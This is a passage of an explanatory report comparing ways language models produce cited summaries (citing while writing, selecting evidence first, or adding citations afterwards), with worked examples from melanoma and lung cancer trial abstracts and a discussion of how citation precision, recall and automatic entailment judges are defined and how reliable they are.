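# Cited summaries from language models: citing while writing, choosing evidence first, or adding citations afterwards

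## What is a cited summary, and what are the three ways to produce one?

A cited summary is a summary written by a large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, with pointers to the parts of the source that support it. The pointers are usually the numbers of source sentences, and sometimes also exact phrases from those sentences. Developers have built such systems for news, question answering and medicine. For example, a doctor reading a clinical trial report often wants to know just one thing, such as which drug the patients received or which adverse events occurred. Each of these topics is called an aspect of the document, and an aspect-based summary must cover one aspect and leave out the rest.

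The systems differ mainly in whether they choose the supporting sentences during, before or after the writing. This timing determines what input the model has when it writes, and therefore which errors can occur.

### Why a summary needs citations at all

Huang and Chang (2023) argued in *Citation* that language models should credit their sources much as search engines do, but they made an exception for summaries. They thought a summary would typically need no citation because it condenses its input without adding information.

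That would be right if models summarised perfectly, but they sometimes add a fact or change one slightly, and a sentence with the wrong dose reads as smoothly as one with the right dose. Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAPLE*, a benchmark of summaries of melanoma trials, that a misreported dosage or adverse-event grade could change a patient's treatment. Without citations, a reader who wants to rule out such errors has to go through the whole source, so the summary saves no work.

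Chu and colleagues want the evidence to make a summary both traceable and locatable. A summary is traceable if a reader can check every claim against a particular source sentence, and a sentence number is enough for that. It is locatable if the reader can quickly find the words that matter. To help with this, they add contributory phrases, which are word-for-word spans inside a cited sentence that the summary relies on, such as a dose or an event rate.

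Citations to shorter pieces of text save readers time. In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) timed annotators who checked summaries of several news articles. Checking took 47 seconds with citations to whole documents and 22 with citations to short spans. In *Attributable by Construction*, Guan (2026) measured 31 seconds per claim with passage citations, 14 with spans, and 9 with a system that cited even shorter spans. Both experiments start from citations to whole documents or passages. Sentences in the trial abstracts used by Chu and colleagues average about 22 words, so citing a phrase instead of a sentence probably saves much less time. Chu and colleagues estimate that saving by counting tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of timing readers.

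A citation can also point to text that doesn't support the sentence. Guan distinguishes provenance, which means that every summary sentence leads to a real passage in the source, from faithfulness, which means that the passage supports the sentence. A system can be built to guarantee provenance, but faithfulness depends on models that make mistakes. Marking the wrong words may even do harm. *HoT* (2025) found that highlights helped students check model answers faster, but it cites earlier work in which poor highlights made people less accurate. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) concludes from a user study that access to the cited sources is not enough, and that readers also benefit from a display that helps them compare the evidence.

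### The task

Chu and colleagues define the task as a mapping. The input is a document *d*, split into numbered sentences, and an aspect *a* from a fixed list. Theirs has 16 aspects, among them participants, intervention, adverse events and funding. The output has three parts:

(*d*, *a*) → (summary, *C*, *P*)

Here *C* is a set of cited sentences and *P* is a set of contributory phrases. Every member of *C* must be a sentence of *d*, and every phrase in *P* must be copied exactly from an unbroken stretch of a cited sentence. The cited sentences must support the summary, and the summary must reflect the phrases. A few lines of code can check that the sentences exist and that the phrases occur in them. Whether the sentences support the summary is a matter of judgement, which causes most of the difficulty in evaluating cited summaries.

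If the document contains nothing on the aspect, the correct output is an abstention, meaning an empty summary with no citations or phrases. The benchmark covers 152 abstracts and 16 aspects, and only 1,799 of the 2,432 combinations have a reference summary. Funding, for example, comes up in just 42 of the abstracts.

The prompt that Chu and colleagues publish includes a worked example based on a seven-sentence abstract about a lung cancer trial, with the sentences numbered from 0. Sentence 1 states the aim and names the two drugs being tested, pembrolizumab and lenvatinib. Sentence 2 gives their doses and schedules. Sentence 3 gives the dose of docetaxel, the control group's drug. The remaining sentences cover background, endpoints and results. For the aspect "intervention", the expected output cites only sentence 2, restates it in one line, and lists the phrases "pembrolizumab 200 mg intravenously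 every 3 weeks" and "lenvatinib 20 mg orally once daily". The prompt discourages citing sentences that only state an objective, though sentence 1 is arguably worth citing too because it names the combination. For "funding", the system should return nothing.

Real cases are longer but have the same structure. The average abstract has 13.6 sentences. The average reference summary has 21 words and is based on 1.44 cited sentences and 3.4 phrases, so the system has to find a small part of the abstract.

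### Three orders of work

In the intrinsic strategy, the model receives the full numbered document and the aspect, and writes the summary, the sentence numbers and the phrases in a single run. As it writes, it can use the whole source and what it has already written, but not what it will write next. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as making each citation choice locally, from left to right. The order of the parts can vary. The prompt of Chu and colleagues asks for the sentence numbers first, then the summary, then the phrases, so the model names its evidence before it starts the summary. This is still the intrinsic strategy, because no separate step fixes the selection and the model can still use the rest of the document.

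The prior-retrieval strategy first selects the relevant sentences or spans from the document, then writes the summary from them. The selected material serves as the citations, so they need no further work. The input to the writing step varies by system. In Guan's pipeline, it is only a list of short claims extracted from the sources, each with an identifier. Slobodkin and colleagues instead provide the source documents with markers around the selected spans, cut off after the last marked span, together with the summary sentences written so far. Their input can therefore still include a good deal of text that was not selected.

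Post-hoc systems write the summary first, using the whole source and with no instruction to cite. A second step then searches the source for sentences that support the finished summary. This step may use another call to a language model or a retriever, a program that ranks source sentences by their similarity to a statement. In its basic form, the second step doesn't change the summary, so a statement the source doesn't support stays in, with either no citation or a bad one.

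The strategies also differ in how many model calls they need. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, note that citing while writing takes one call, while choosing evidence first, or adding it afterwards with a language model, takes several. The strategies can also be combined. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, have one model write an answer with citations, then a second, specially trained model add missing citations and delete irrelevant ones without changing the wording.

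### Other names for the same things

The field has no settled vocabulary. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers on generating text with evidence and found that 75% use the term "citing", 62% "attributing" and 13% "quoting", with some overlap. Most of these papers cite evidence in units larger than a sentence. Whole documents are cited in 43% of them and paragraphs in 40%, compared with sentences in 12% and tokens in 2%.

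Names for the strategies also vary. Besides the works above, *C²-Cite* (2026) has its own pair of terms. A dash in the table means the work has no separate name for that order.

| Work | Intrinsic | Prior-retrieval | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Chang | – | pre-hoc | post-hoc |
| Qian and colleagues | pre-hoc | – | post-hoc |
| Saxena and colleagues | generation-time (G-Cite) | – | post-hoc (P-Cite) |
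| *C²-Cite* | in-generation | – | post-hoc |
| Buchmann and Gurevych | generative | attribution-first | post-hoc |
| Schreieder and colleagues | – | post-retrieval | post-generation |

Writers also speak of in-line citation for the intrinsic strategy, and of prior attribution or attribute-first for prior-retrieval.

The term "pre-hoc" has two meanings. Huang and Chang used it for a system that fetches documents first and then writes from them. Qian and colleagues use it for citations that the model produces as ordinary tokens while it writes, which is the intrinsic strategy, although the term sounds like evidence-first. Both uses could arise from a system such as a search-backed chatbot, which may fetch ten pages before it writes but choose the evidence for each statement from those pages as it goes. When the task is to summarise one given document, there is nothing to fetch, and only the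 choice of evidence within the document matters.

"In-generation" also has two meanings. In *C²-Cite* it means writing citations along with the text. In the survey by Schreieder and colleagues it means a system that decides, partway through an answer, to search for more evidence. The survey classes summarising supplied documents as "in-context" attribution, a category based on where the source comes from, and all three strategies fit within it.

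### Subclaims, entailment and scores

To compare the strategies, evaluators need to score the summaries they produce. A summary can be partly right, so evaluators first split it into subclaims, each a single factual statement. A language model usually does the splitting.

An entailment model, which many papers call an NLI (natural language inference) model, then takes a premise and a hypothesis and returns 1 if the premise supports the hypothesis and 0 if not. If the premise is sentence 2 of the lung cancer abstract, for example, "patients took lenvatinib once a day" should get a 1 and "lenvatinib prolonged survival" should get a 0. A 0 can mean either that the premise contradicts the hypothesis or that it doesn't address it. Guan needed to tell these cases apart to find disagreements between news articles, and so used a model with three possible verdicts.

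Precision is the share of what the system delivered that should be there, and recall is the share of what should be there that the system delivered. Suppose the reference summary of the intervention splits into four subclaims: pembrolizumab at 200 mg, pembrolizumab intravenously every three weeks, lenvatinib at 20 mg, and lenvatinib by mouth once a day. A system writes that patients received 200 mg of pembrolizumab intravenously every three weeks plus lenvatinib, and that the control group received docetaxel. This text has four subclaims: the pembrolizumab dose, its route and schedule, the use of lenvatinib, and the docetaxel. The reference supports three of them, so precision is 3/4. The system's text supports only the two pembrolizumab subclaims of the reference, so recall is 2/4.

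F1 combines the two numbers into one, as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here gives 0.6. This kind of average is used because it stays close to the lower of the two values. The same formula works for citations. A system that cites all seven sentences when only one is right has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/7, so the ordinary average would be 0.57, while F1 is only 0.25.

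These numbers are less reliable than they look because they depend on how the summary is split into subclaims and how entailment is judged. If the splitter had kept each drug's dose and schedule together, the same summary would contain three subclaims instead of four, and precision would fall from 3/4 to 2/3. When Chu and colleagues tried a different splitting model, scores changed by one or two points on average and the ranking of systems hardly changed, so comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies. Entailment judgements can be less reliable still. Buchmann and Gurevych cite a finding that the accuracy of automatic citation judges can drop to about 50% when the link between evidence and statement is complex.

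The docetaxel subclaim in the example is true, and sentence 3 of the abstract supports it. It lowers precision only because the control group's drug is not part of the intervention. This makes it irrelevant content, meaning content that the source supports but that falls outside the aspect being summarized. If the system also cites sentence 3, the citation supports a statement that does not belong in the summary.

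## How can a citation be valid and still count as an error?

The citation for docetaxel is valid, but it points to evidence that nobody asked for. Evaluators disagree about whether to deduct points for this, and Chu and colleagues changed their scoring between two versions of the same paper. Such a citation lowered the score in the January 2026 version, which called the benchmark PCoA, but it doesn't in the revision, *MAPLE*.

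### Scoring the summary

Write *s* for the system's summary and *L* for the list of its subclaims. A subscript zero marks what the human annotators produced, so *s*₀ is the reference summary and *L*₀ is the list of its subclaims. *DocLens* (2023), a method for evaluating medical text, supplied the two scores that Chu and colleagues use for content:

claim recall = (subclaims in *L*₀ that *s* supports) / (all subclaims in *L*₀)

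claim precision = (subclaims in *L* that *s*₀ supports) / (all subclaims in *L*)

Both formulas compare the two summaries without using the source document, so claim precision can fall because the system made something up or because it reported something true that the reference leaves out. *MAPLE* describes low claim precision as a sign of hallucination (invented content). *DocLens* treats claim precision as a measure of conciseness, which fits the docetaxel case better.

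### Two definitions of citation precision

Now let *C* be the set of sentences the system cites and *C*₀ the set the annotators cited. The older definition comes from Chu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TRACSUM*, an earlier benchmark of melanoma abstracts by an overlapping team, and PCoA kept it:

reference-based citation precision = (sentences in *C* that support *s* and are also in *C*₀) / (all sentences in *C*)

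A citation has to pass two tests here. It must support the summary, which in practice means at least one of its subclaims, and the annotators must have chosen the same sentence. *MAPLE* drops the second test:

reference-free citation precision = (sentences in *C* that support at least one subclaim in *L*) / (all sentences in *C*)

This is simply the share of citations that are valid. It can't detect a statement that has no citation at all, so *MAPLE* adds a companion score that runs in the other direction:

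share of backed subclaims = (subclaims in *L* that at least one sentence in *C* supports) / (all subclaims in *L*)

Citation recall still depends on the annotators. In *MAPLE*, recall is the share of sentences in *C*₀ that the system also cited. *TRACSUM* counts a sentence cited by both only if it also supports the system's summary.

The abbreviations are easy to confuse. In PCoA, C stands for "claim" and S for "sentence", while in *MAPLE*, C stands for "citation" and S for "summary". A "C-F1" of 0.86 therefore describes the content in PCoA but the citations in *MAPLE*. The full names are not consistent either. *DocLens* and *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) use "citation recall" for the share of statements that their citations support. This is close to *MAPLE*'s share of backed subclaims and doesn't depend on which sentences an annotator chose.

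### One trial, scored both ways

The PCoA version includes an example in which all three strategies summarise the same abstract, from *A phase I dose-escalation, safety/tolerability, and preliminary efficacy study* (Kiyohara, Tanemura and colleagues, 2022). The Japanese trial tested GEN0101, a drug made from the inactivated envelope of a virus, by injecting it into the tumours of six patients with advanced melanoma. Three received a low dose of 30,000 mNAU (milli neuraminidase units) and three a high dose of 60,000.

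For the aspect "intervention", the annotators cited sentence 2, which reports the injections into the tumour, and sentence 4, which gives the doses. Their reference summary states the drug, the route and the two doses.

The intrinsic system gets all of that right and adds that the patients had stage IIIC or IV melanoma. It cites sentences 1, 2 and 4, but sentence 1 is about the group's earlier findings on the virus envelope and supports nothing in the summary.

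The prior-retrieval system selects sentences 2 and 4 and writes one line from them, with nothing added.

The post-hoc system writes its summary from the whole abstract and includes much more: the phase of the trial, the number of patients, safety, tolerability, antitumour effects, and rises in interferon and in the activity of natural killer cells, a type of immune cell. Its second step searches for evidence for all of this and returns seven sentences (2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10). Chu and colleagues mark all seven as supporting the summary.

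The additions have a basis in the trial. Its main purpose was to test safety and tolerability, and Kiyohara and colleagues did observe the immune changes, though natural killer cell activity had risen in only four of the six patients by week 8, and interferon in only two at week 2. The problem is that the question was what the patients were given, and the answer also includes how they responded.

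| Strategy | Sentences cited | Reference-based precision | F1 | Reference-free precision | F1 | Claim precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 1, 2, 4 | 2/3 | 0.80 | 2/3 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Prior-retrieval | 2, 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Post-hoc | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9, 10 | 2/7 | 0.44 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Chu and colleagues published the F1 scores that use reference-based precision. The reference-free figures were calculated for this report from their published marks. All three systems cite both of the annotators' sentences, so citation recall is 1 for each and only precision varies.

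Whether the intrinsic or the post-hoc system ranks higher here depends on which definition is used. On the reference-based count, the post-hoc system is clearly the worst, because five of its seven citations are to sentences the annotators didn't choose. On the reference-free count, it is perfect, tied with prior-retrieval, and the intrinsic system comes last because of sentence 1. One abstract isn't enough to tell which strategy is better in general.

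The last column also has to be calculated. The published F1 scores for claims are 0.857 for intrinsic, 1 for prior-retrieval and 0.364 for post-hoc. Chu and colleagues give a claim recall of 1 for post-hoc, and it should be 1 for intrinsic too, since that summary contains everything in the reference. When recall is 1, F1 = 2*p* / (*p* + 1), where *p* is precision, so *p* = F1 / (2 − F1). This gives a precision of 0.75 for intrinsic and about 0.22 for post-hoc, which would fit three subclaims out of four and two out of nine.

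The intrinsic system's missing quarter is almost certainly the stage of the melanoma, which comes from sentence 2. The annotators cited that sentence too. Neither definition of citation precision can detect this kind of irrelevant content, because the citation is correct and only part of the sentence belongs in the summary.

### What each definition misses

Suppose someone deletes the five extra citations from the post-hoc output and leaves its summary unchanged. Reference-based precision rises from 2/7 to 1, but the reader is worse off, because the statements about safety and immune response now have no evidence attached. It seems odd to call those citations errors when removing them does harm, and they only make visible an error in the summary.

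The reference-free definition has the opposite weakness because a longer summary makes more citations valid. If a system copies out the entire abstract and cites every sentence, each citation supports the statement copied from it, so reference-free precision is 1. Citation recall, claim recall and the share of backed subclaims are also 1. Of *MAPLE*'s content and citation scores, only claim precision would reveal the problem. Reference-based precision would also reveal it, because it would be about 0.11 with 13.6 sentences in the average abstract and 1.44 in the average reference.

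*MAPLE* reports a milder case. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the lowest claim precision of the 11 models tested, 61.0%, although cited sentences supported 85.6% of its subclaims. At least 24.6% of its subclaims (85.6 minus 61.0) therefore had support in a cited sentence but not in the reference. Some of these must be irrelevant content, and others may be relevant details that the annotators left out. The citation score barely reflects this. GPT-5.2's reference-free precision was 86.5%, only 2.4 points below that of GLM-5.1, an open-weight Chinese model whose claim precision was almost 17 points higher.

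The annotators' choices are partly arbitrary, which is still a good reason to drop the comparison with them. The same fact may appear in an abstract's aims, results and conclusion. A system that cited sentence 1 of the lung cancer abstract, which is arguably worth citing, would lose points under the reference-based definition. A careful human would also appear to make a fair number of citation errors. Chu and colleagues had a second annotator label 20 of the abstracts independently. If one annotator is treated as the system and the other as the reference, the citation F1 averages 0.85, and only 0.77 for the group of aspects that covers the intervention, the comparator, the medicines and the treatment duration.

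The reference-free definition seems better for diagnosis, as long as claim precision is always reported with it. Together, the two scores distinguish a bad citation from a valid citation of irrelevant material, while the reference-based score counts both as the same error. An evaluator who wants a single citation score and is mainly worried about systems straying from the requested aspect has reason to prefer the older, reference-based definition.

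### How far can the automatic judges be trusted?

All of these scores need a judge to decide whether one text supports another, except citation recall in *MAPLE*, which only compares sentence numbers. *TRACSUM* and *MAPLE* both use an entailment model called TRUE, and both check it against human judgments using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the outputs in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

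For *TRACSUM*, one annotator rescored one system's output on ten abstracts. Averaged over the four claim and citation scores, the correlation with the annotator was 0.61 for TRUE, 0.71 for the language model Mistral Large and 0.80 for GPT-4o. *MAPLE* used a larger check, in which two annotators judged 160 outputs from GLM-5.1. They agreed on 91.7% of 2,688 judgements, then settled the rest. The correlation was highest for citation precision (0.82), followed by the share of backed subclaims and the two claim scores (0.79 or 0.80). It was lowest for the phrase scores, which rely on a different model, and fell to 0.63 for one of them. It isn't clear why TRUE does so much better in *MAPLE* than in *TRACSUM*. The *TRACSUM* estimate is shaky because it rests on ten abstracts and one annotator, so the newer figures from *MAPLE* probably deserve more weight.

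TRUE's averages are more reliable than its individual scores, evidently because many of its mistakes cancel out. In the *TRACSUM* check, citation precision was 78.1% when scored by the human and 79.5% when scored by TRUE. Claim recall was 81.1% and 78.2%, respectively.

Some of those mistakes are about wording. According to the reference for one trial of radiation therapy, 27 participants were assigned to radiation therapy, and one system wrote that 27 were assigned to "the RT group". TRUE did not match the two statements, so claim recall was only 2/4. Another system made the same statement with the abbreviation spelled out and scored 3/4. GPT-4o handled the abbreviation correctly.

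The human verdicts are also open to question. In another case, the reference described a study that included 533 patients with a certain kind of melanoma, and the system wrote that 533 patients received nivolumab plus ipilimumab. TRUE flagged a mismatch, but the annotator did not, because the number 533 is in the reference. The reference mentions neither drug, so TRUE's stricter verdict is at least defensible.

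Both benchmarks also test each cited sentence separately, whereas earlier methods usually tested whether the cited sentences together support a statement. Separate testing can cause good evidence to be counted as an error. In the GEN0101 abstract, sentence 2 gives the route and sentence 4 gives the doses. If the splitting model produces the subclaim "patients received 30,000 mNAU by injection into the tumour", neither sentence fully supports it alone, and a strict judge would reject both.

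The measured error rate can depend more on how strict the judge is than on how good the citations are. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave the same cited answers about scientific papers to five automatic judges. The most lenient judge marked about 3% of the citations as unsupported, and the strictest marked up to 18%. They also tested the judges on 208 claim-passage pairs that people had already labelled. The lenient judge accepted 90% of the good citations but rejected only 54% of the bad ones. The strictest, an entailment model, rejected 97% of the bad ones but accepted only 25% of the good ones, so many of the citations in its 18% were false alarms. They also compared three of the judges citation by citation. These judges mostly agreed on which citations were supported, but 60% to 80% of the citations that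 one judge flagged were accepted by another.

This seems to conflict with *MAPLE*, where replacing TRUE with another entailment model changed the citation F1 by about half a point on average and barely changed the models' ranking. The material may explain the difference, since *MAPLE* compares short subclaims with single sentences that often use the same words, while Goo and colleagues compare whole sentences with longer passages from research papers. In both studies the judge affects the level of the scores, so a validity of 90% means little unless the judge is named. Human scores also help to interpret that figure. When Chu and colleagues ran the annotators' own citations through TRUE, more than 88% counted as valid for nearly every aspect. A system at about 90% therefore scores roughly the same as the annotators, and the remaining 10% may be mostly noise from the judge.

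Results for other judges vary widely. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, scored summaries of clinical trials with a small entailment model and found a correlation of only about 0.30 with human ratings, based on 51 summaries and one annotator. Recent language models do much better. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three of them, including GPT-5.2, agreed with one annotator on 90% to 95% of about 100 claims and with another on 80% to 90%. Two annotators who both labelled 49 of the claims agreed on 88% of them, so the models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

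Long reports are harder to judge. Hwang and colleagues had experts check reports by research assistants such as OpenAI's Deep Research. When the experts and a language model judged the same claims, they agreed 75% of the time on citation precision and 69% on citation recall, and the model was usually more lenient. The benchmark they studied scores relevance separately, as the share of paragraphs that directly address the question, because such systems strayed off topic more often than they made things up. The model and the experts agreed on which of two reports was more relevant, or that they were tied, in only 43% to 55% of comparisons. When shown the disputed passages, the experts insisted on their own answer about one time in six, and those who knew the subject best generally called the difference a matter of opinion.

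## What happens when the model writes the summary and its citations together?

In the intrinsic strategy, the model produces a sentence number the same way it produces a word, and no step checks whether the cited sentence supports the claim.

### How a model produces a citation

The model receives the numbered source with an instruction to cite, and writes its output one token at a time. At each step it computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability

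*p*(next token | instructions, numbered source, output so far)

and picks one of the likelier tokens. Numbers are tokens too, so when the output reaches a point where a citation belongs, numbers become likely and the model picks one.

Suppose a model is summarising the intervention in the lung cancer abstract and has just written that patients took 20 mg of lenvatinib once a day. The citation number 2 should be very likely to come next, because sentence 2 contains almost the same words. The number 3 may also get some probability, because sentence 3 gives a dose too, though of docetaxel. Unlike an entailment model's output, this probability only reflects how well a number fits the preceding text. In a well-trained model, a sentence whose number gets a high probability usually supports the claim, but nothing guarantees it. Chu, Frihat and colleagues (2026), in *PCoA*, identify the lack of a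 check for support as the strategy's weakness. The intrinsic system's stray citation to a sentence about earlier research, in the GEN0101 example, is a typical result.

The model can't revise what it has already written. If it writes the claim before the citation and then finds no support, it can only cite weaker evidence or leave the claim uncited. If it writes the sentence numbers first, the summary can still make claims that the cited sentences don't support. A model that reasons before it answers can look for evidence in its reasoning, but this strategy doesn't require it to.

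### What can go wrong

A citation can be invalid in several ways, and a claim can also lack a citation. The examples below again use the lung cancer abstract, whose sentences are numbered 0 to 6.

| Failure | Example | What it takes to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed output | The list of sentence numbers breaks off halfway | A simple program |
| Pointer to nothing | The model cites sentence 7 | A simple program |
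| Existing sentence, no support | The model cites sentence 3 for the dose of lenvatinib | Comparing the claim with the sentence |
| Missing citation | Nothing the model cites gives the dose of lenvatinib | Comparing the claim with all cited sentences |

A model that counts sentences from 1 instead of 0 could make both of the middle errors, because it would cite the last sentence as number 7 and sentence 2 as number 3. A program would catch only the citation to number 7.

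How often the output is malformed depends heavily on the model. Chu and colleagues gave four models the same prompt for 1,799 combinations of abstract and aspect. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 followed the required format every time, and Llama 3.1 broke it three times. Mistral Large followed it in only 1,609 cases, so more than a tenth of its responses were irregular. Chu and colleagues reviewed the irregular responses by hand and excluded nine as invalid. All four models date from early 2025 or earlier, and current models probably do better.

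Mistral Large had a citation F1 of 0.655, close to the 0.672 of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but its score depended partly on manual review. A product with nobody to repair the output would have lost some of those citations. Perfectly formatted citations also don't necessarily support the summary. For outcomes and findings, the automatic judge found that at most 65% of the sentences DeepSeek-V3 cited supported its summary, compared with more than 88% of those the annotators cited.

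### Prompting a model to cite

The simplest approach is to ask for citations in the prompt. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, tested it with ALCE, an early benchmark for cited answers to questions. Their basic prompt contained five numbered passages of about 100 words each, an instruction to cite them, and two worked examples. They measured citation recall, the share of sentences that the cited passages together fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that are relevant to a fully supported sentence.

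On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the early 2023 version of ChatGPT reached a citation recall of 73.6% and a precision of 72.5%. On ELI5, which asks for longer explanations, both were about 50%. LLaMA-13B, which was not trained to follow instructions, had a recall of 10.6% on ASQA, while Vicuna-13B, a version of it that was, reached 51.1%. Gao and colleagues observed that the original LLaMA models could copy facts from the passages but often cited the wrong passage or none at all, which suggests that using a source and citing it are partly separate skills.

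Gao and colleagues also found a simple way to improve the citations. They sampled four answers to each question, scored them with the entailment model TRUE, and kept the one with the highest citation recall. On ASQA, this raised recall to 84.8% and precision to 81.6%, with almost no change in the correctness of the answers.

Some of that gain is not real, because TRUE, the model that chose the answers, also scored them. In a smaller test with human graders, recall on ASQA rose by 4.6 points, from 74.7% to 79.3%, compared with 8.6 points when TRUE did the scoring. On ELI5 the human graders confirmed most of the gain (8.9 points, compared with 10.2 from TRUE). Reranking adds the missing check, but only after the answers are written, and the best of the four may still contain bad citations.

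### Training a model to cite

Training can improve citations without adding a check while the model writes. In *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations*, Fierro, Amplayo and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write a list of questions and then a cited summary that answers them, all in one run. One version generated its own questions, and another copied them from a list that a separate model had prepared for each source passage.

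Planning improved the citations only slightly. The cited passages supported 72.6% of the cited sentences without a plan, 74.2% with invented questions and 74.4% with copied ones. This score covers only sentences that have a citation, so missing citations don't lower it. Copied questions improved the content more, raising the overlap with the reference summaries from 63.7 to 73.0 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences.

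The training summaries originally had no citations. Fierro and colleagues used an entailment model to find the passage most likely to support each sentence, and inserted the citation afterwards. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *LongCite*, did something similar on a larger scale:

1. A language model writes a question about a long text and answers it.
2. A retriever uses the answer to find relevant chunks of 128 tokens, and the language model adds citations to these chunks.
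3. The language model narrows each citation down to the supporting sentences.
4. A filter discards examples with too few citations.

This gave 44,600 examples. So in both projects, the model learns to cite while writing by imitating citations that other programs added afterwards, without carrying out the search that produced them.

The effect was still large for a small model. Llama 3.1 8B had an average citation F1 of 19.7% on Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, which uses GPT-4o as the judge. LongCite-8B, which they trained from it, reached 72.0%, compared with 65.6% for GPT-4o. LongCite-8B also cited shorter passages, averaging 85 tokens, while GPT-4o's averaged 220 tokens, or about six sentences.

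The lead over GPT-4o comes from question answering. On GovReport, the only dataset devoted to summaries, training raised the F1 from 16.8% to 78.5%. GPT-4o scored slightly higher, at 79.8%, and GLM-4, a larger model from 2024, scored 87.1%.

*SelfCite* (2025) is self-supervised, taking its training signal from the model itself instead of labelled citations. It removes parts of the source over several runs to find which ones affect the output. This measures influence, but a sentence can influence a claim without supporting it.

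Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *C²-Cite*, blame many errors on the citation marker itself. During its initial training, a model sees a bracketed 2 in countless texts where it refers to different things, so the marker has little meaning of its own. As a result, the model may misread it or produce one that matches no document. Their remedy changes how the model represents and chooses markers. Inside a model, each token corresponds to a vector, a list of numbers that captures something of its meaning. Yu and colleagues give the marker for document *i* the average vector of all the tokens in that document, **c**ᵢ. At each step, a small classifier decides whether the next token should be a word or a citation. For a citation, the model turns its current internal state into a vector **z** and computes

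*p*(document *i*) = exp(**c**ᵢ · **z**) / Σⱼ exp(**c**ⱼ · **z**)

The sum runs over the supplied documents, so the model can only choose one that exists. The product **c**ᵢ · **z** is large when the two vectors are similar, so documents with a similar meaning score higher. Similarity in meaning is closer to support than a familiar-looking number is, but it doesn't test whether the document supports the claim.

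With Llama 3 8B, this method reached an average citation F1 of 53.2% on the three ALCE datasets, while the best earlier method in the comparison reached 50.3%. The 5.8% improvement reported in the abstract is relative. The method seems to depend mostly on the averaged vectors, since F1 on ASQA fell from 75.3% to 48.8% without them.

### Right answer, wrong citation

Some citations fail because the claim is false and no source could support it. Buchmann and Gurevych distinguish this from cases where the claim is right and only the citation is wrong. In their example, a user asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. A model that answers "1960" has the answer wrong, while one that gives the right date but cites an unrelated document instead of the one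 about the capital has made only a citation error.

Buchmann and Gurevych measured this second kind of failure using questions with known answers and known evidence. They dropped the questions a model got wrong and calculated how much of the evidence it cited for the rest. This method needs no entailment model, and dropping the wrong answers can change the result considerably. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require two to four linked facts, Qwen3-32B cited 62.5% of the evidence overall but 76.1% for the questions it answered correctly.

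In a test of 18 models, all those with at least three billion parameters cited the evidence more than 95% of the time when a single document contained it. Models missed more of the evidence when an answer depended on several documents. Even on the MuSiQue questions they answered correctly, Llama 3.3 70B cited only 49.1% of the evidence, and GPT-5.2, the best model, cited 87.0%. Most models tended to cite the document that contains the answer and leave out the ones that lead up to it. They generally cited too few documents. Their later citations were also less accurate than their first, except for the GPT models, which had high precision throughout.

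The same thing could easily happen in a summary. If an abstract reports a survival rate for "the combination group", the reader also needs the sentence that explains which drugs were combined. A model will probably cite only the sentence with the survival rate. Most aspects in the melanoma abstracts need just one or two sentences, so the problem is likely to matter more in longer documents.

As a remedy, Buchmann and Gurevych score every source document on the probability with which the model generated the citation, the similarity a retriever finds, and the model's attention. Attention here means the internal weights that determine how strongly each part of the input affects the next token. They rank the documents by a weighted sum of these scores and cite the top ones. Across six models, the combination improved on the models' own citations by at least 5% in relative terms, averaged over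 all datasets. An increase from 60% to 63% would be a 5% relative gain.

For summaries, attention seems to be the most useful signal. On GovReport and a set of questions about scientific papers, attention-based citation alone beat the models' own citations by an average of at least 10% in relative terms, and adding the other signals didn't improve the results further. Models apparently contain better information about their sources than they put into their citations. However, on these two datasets the method always returns the two highest-ranked passages, even if neither supports the claim, so it can't be used to identify claims that have no evidence.

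### What output constraints can guarantee

A program can prevent citations to nonexistent sources by blocking, at each point where a citation belongs, every number that doesn't match a source sentence. *C²-Cite* gets the same result by letting the model choose only among the supplied documents. A program can also reject any quote that isn't in the source. Fierro and colleagues mention GopherCite, a 2022 system by Menick and colleagues that already backed its answers with verbatim quotes from web pages.

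These checks guarantee that the cited source is real, but not that it supports the claim. The phrase "lenvatinib 20 mg orally once daily" is in the lung cancer abstract, so it would pass the check even if the summary cited it for the claim that lenvatinib prolonged survival. Yu and colleagues print a sample answer in which their model cites document 3 for the claim that penguins' hunting methods suit Antarctic conditions. The excerpt they print from document 3 is about polar bears and penguins never meeting, and doesn't mention hunting.

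Constraints may make errors harder to find. If a model was about to cite sentence 7 of an abstract that ends at 6, blocking that number forces it to choose another. Any program could have caught the invalid number, but only a careful reader or an entailment model will notice that a valid number points to the wrong sentence. It may therefore be better to let the model make the error, then reject the output and try again. Requiring a citation for every sentence has a similar drawback, because the model then has no way to show that it found no evidence.

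### Does asking for citations change the summary?

In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, Yuan and Zhang (2025) had GPT-4.1 summarise 100 documents from each of eight datasets, using several prompts. In one prompt, they asked only for a concise and accurate summary. In another, they also asked for one to three supporting sentences for each sentence of the summary.

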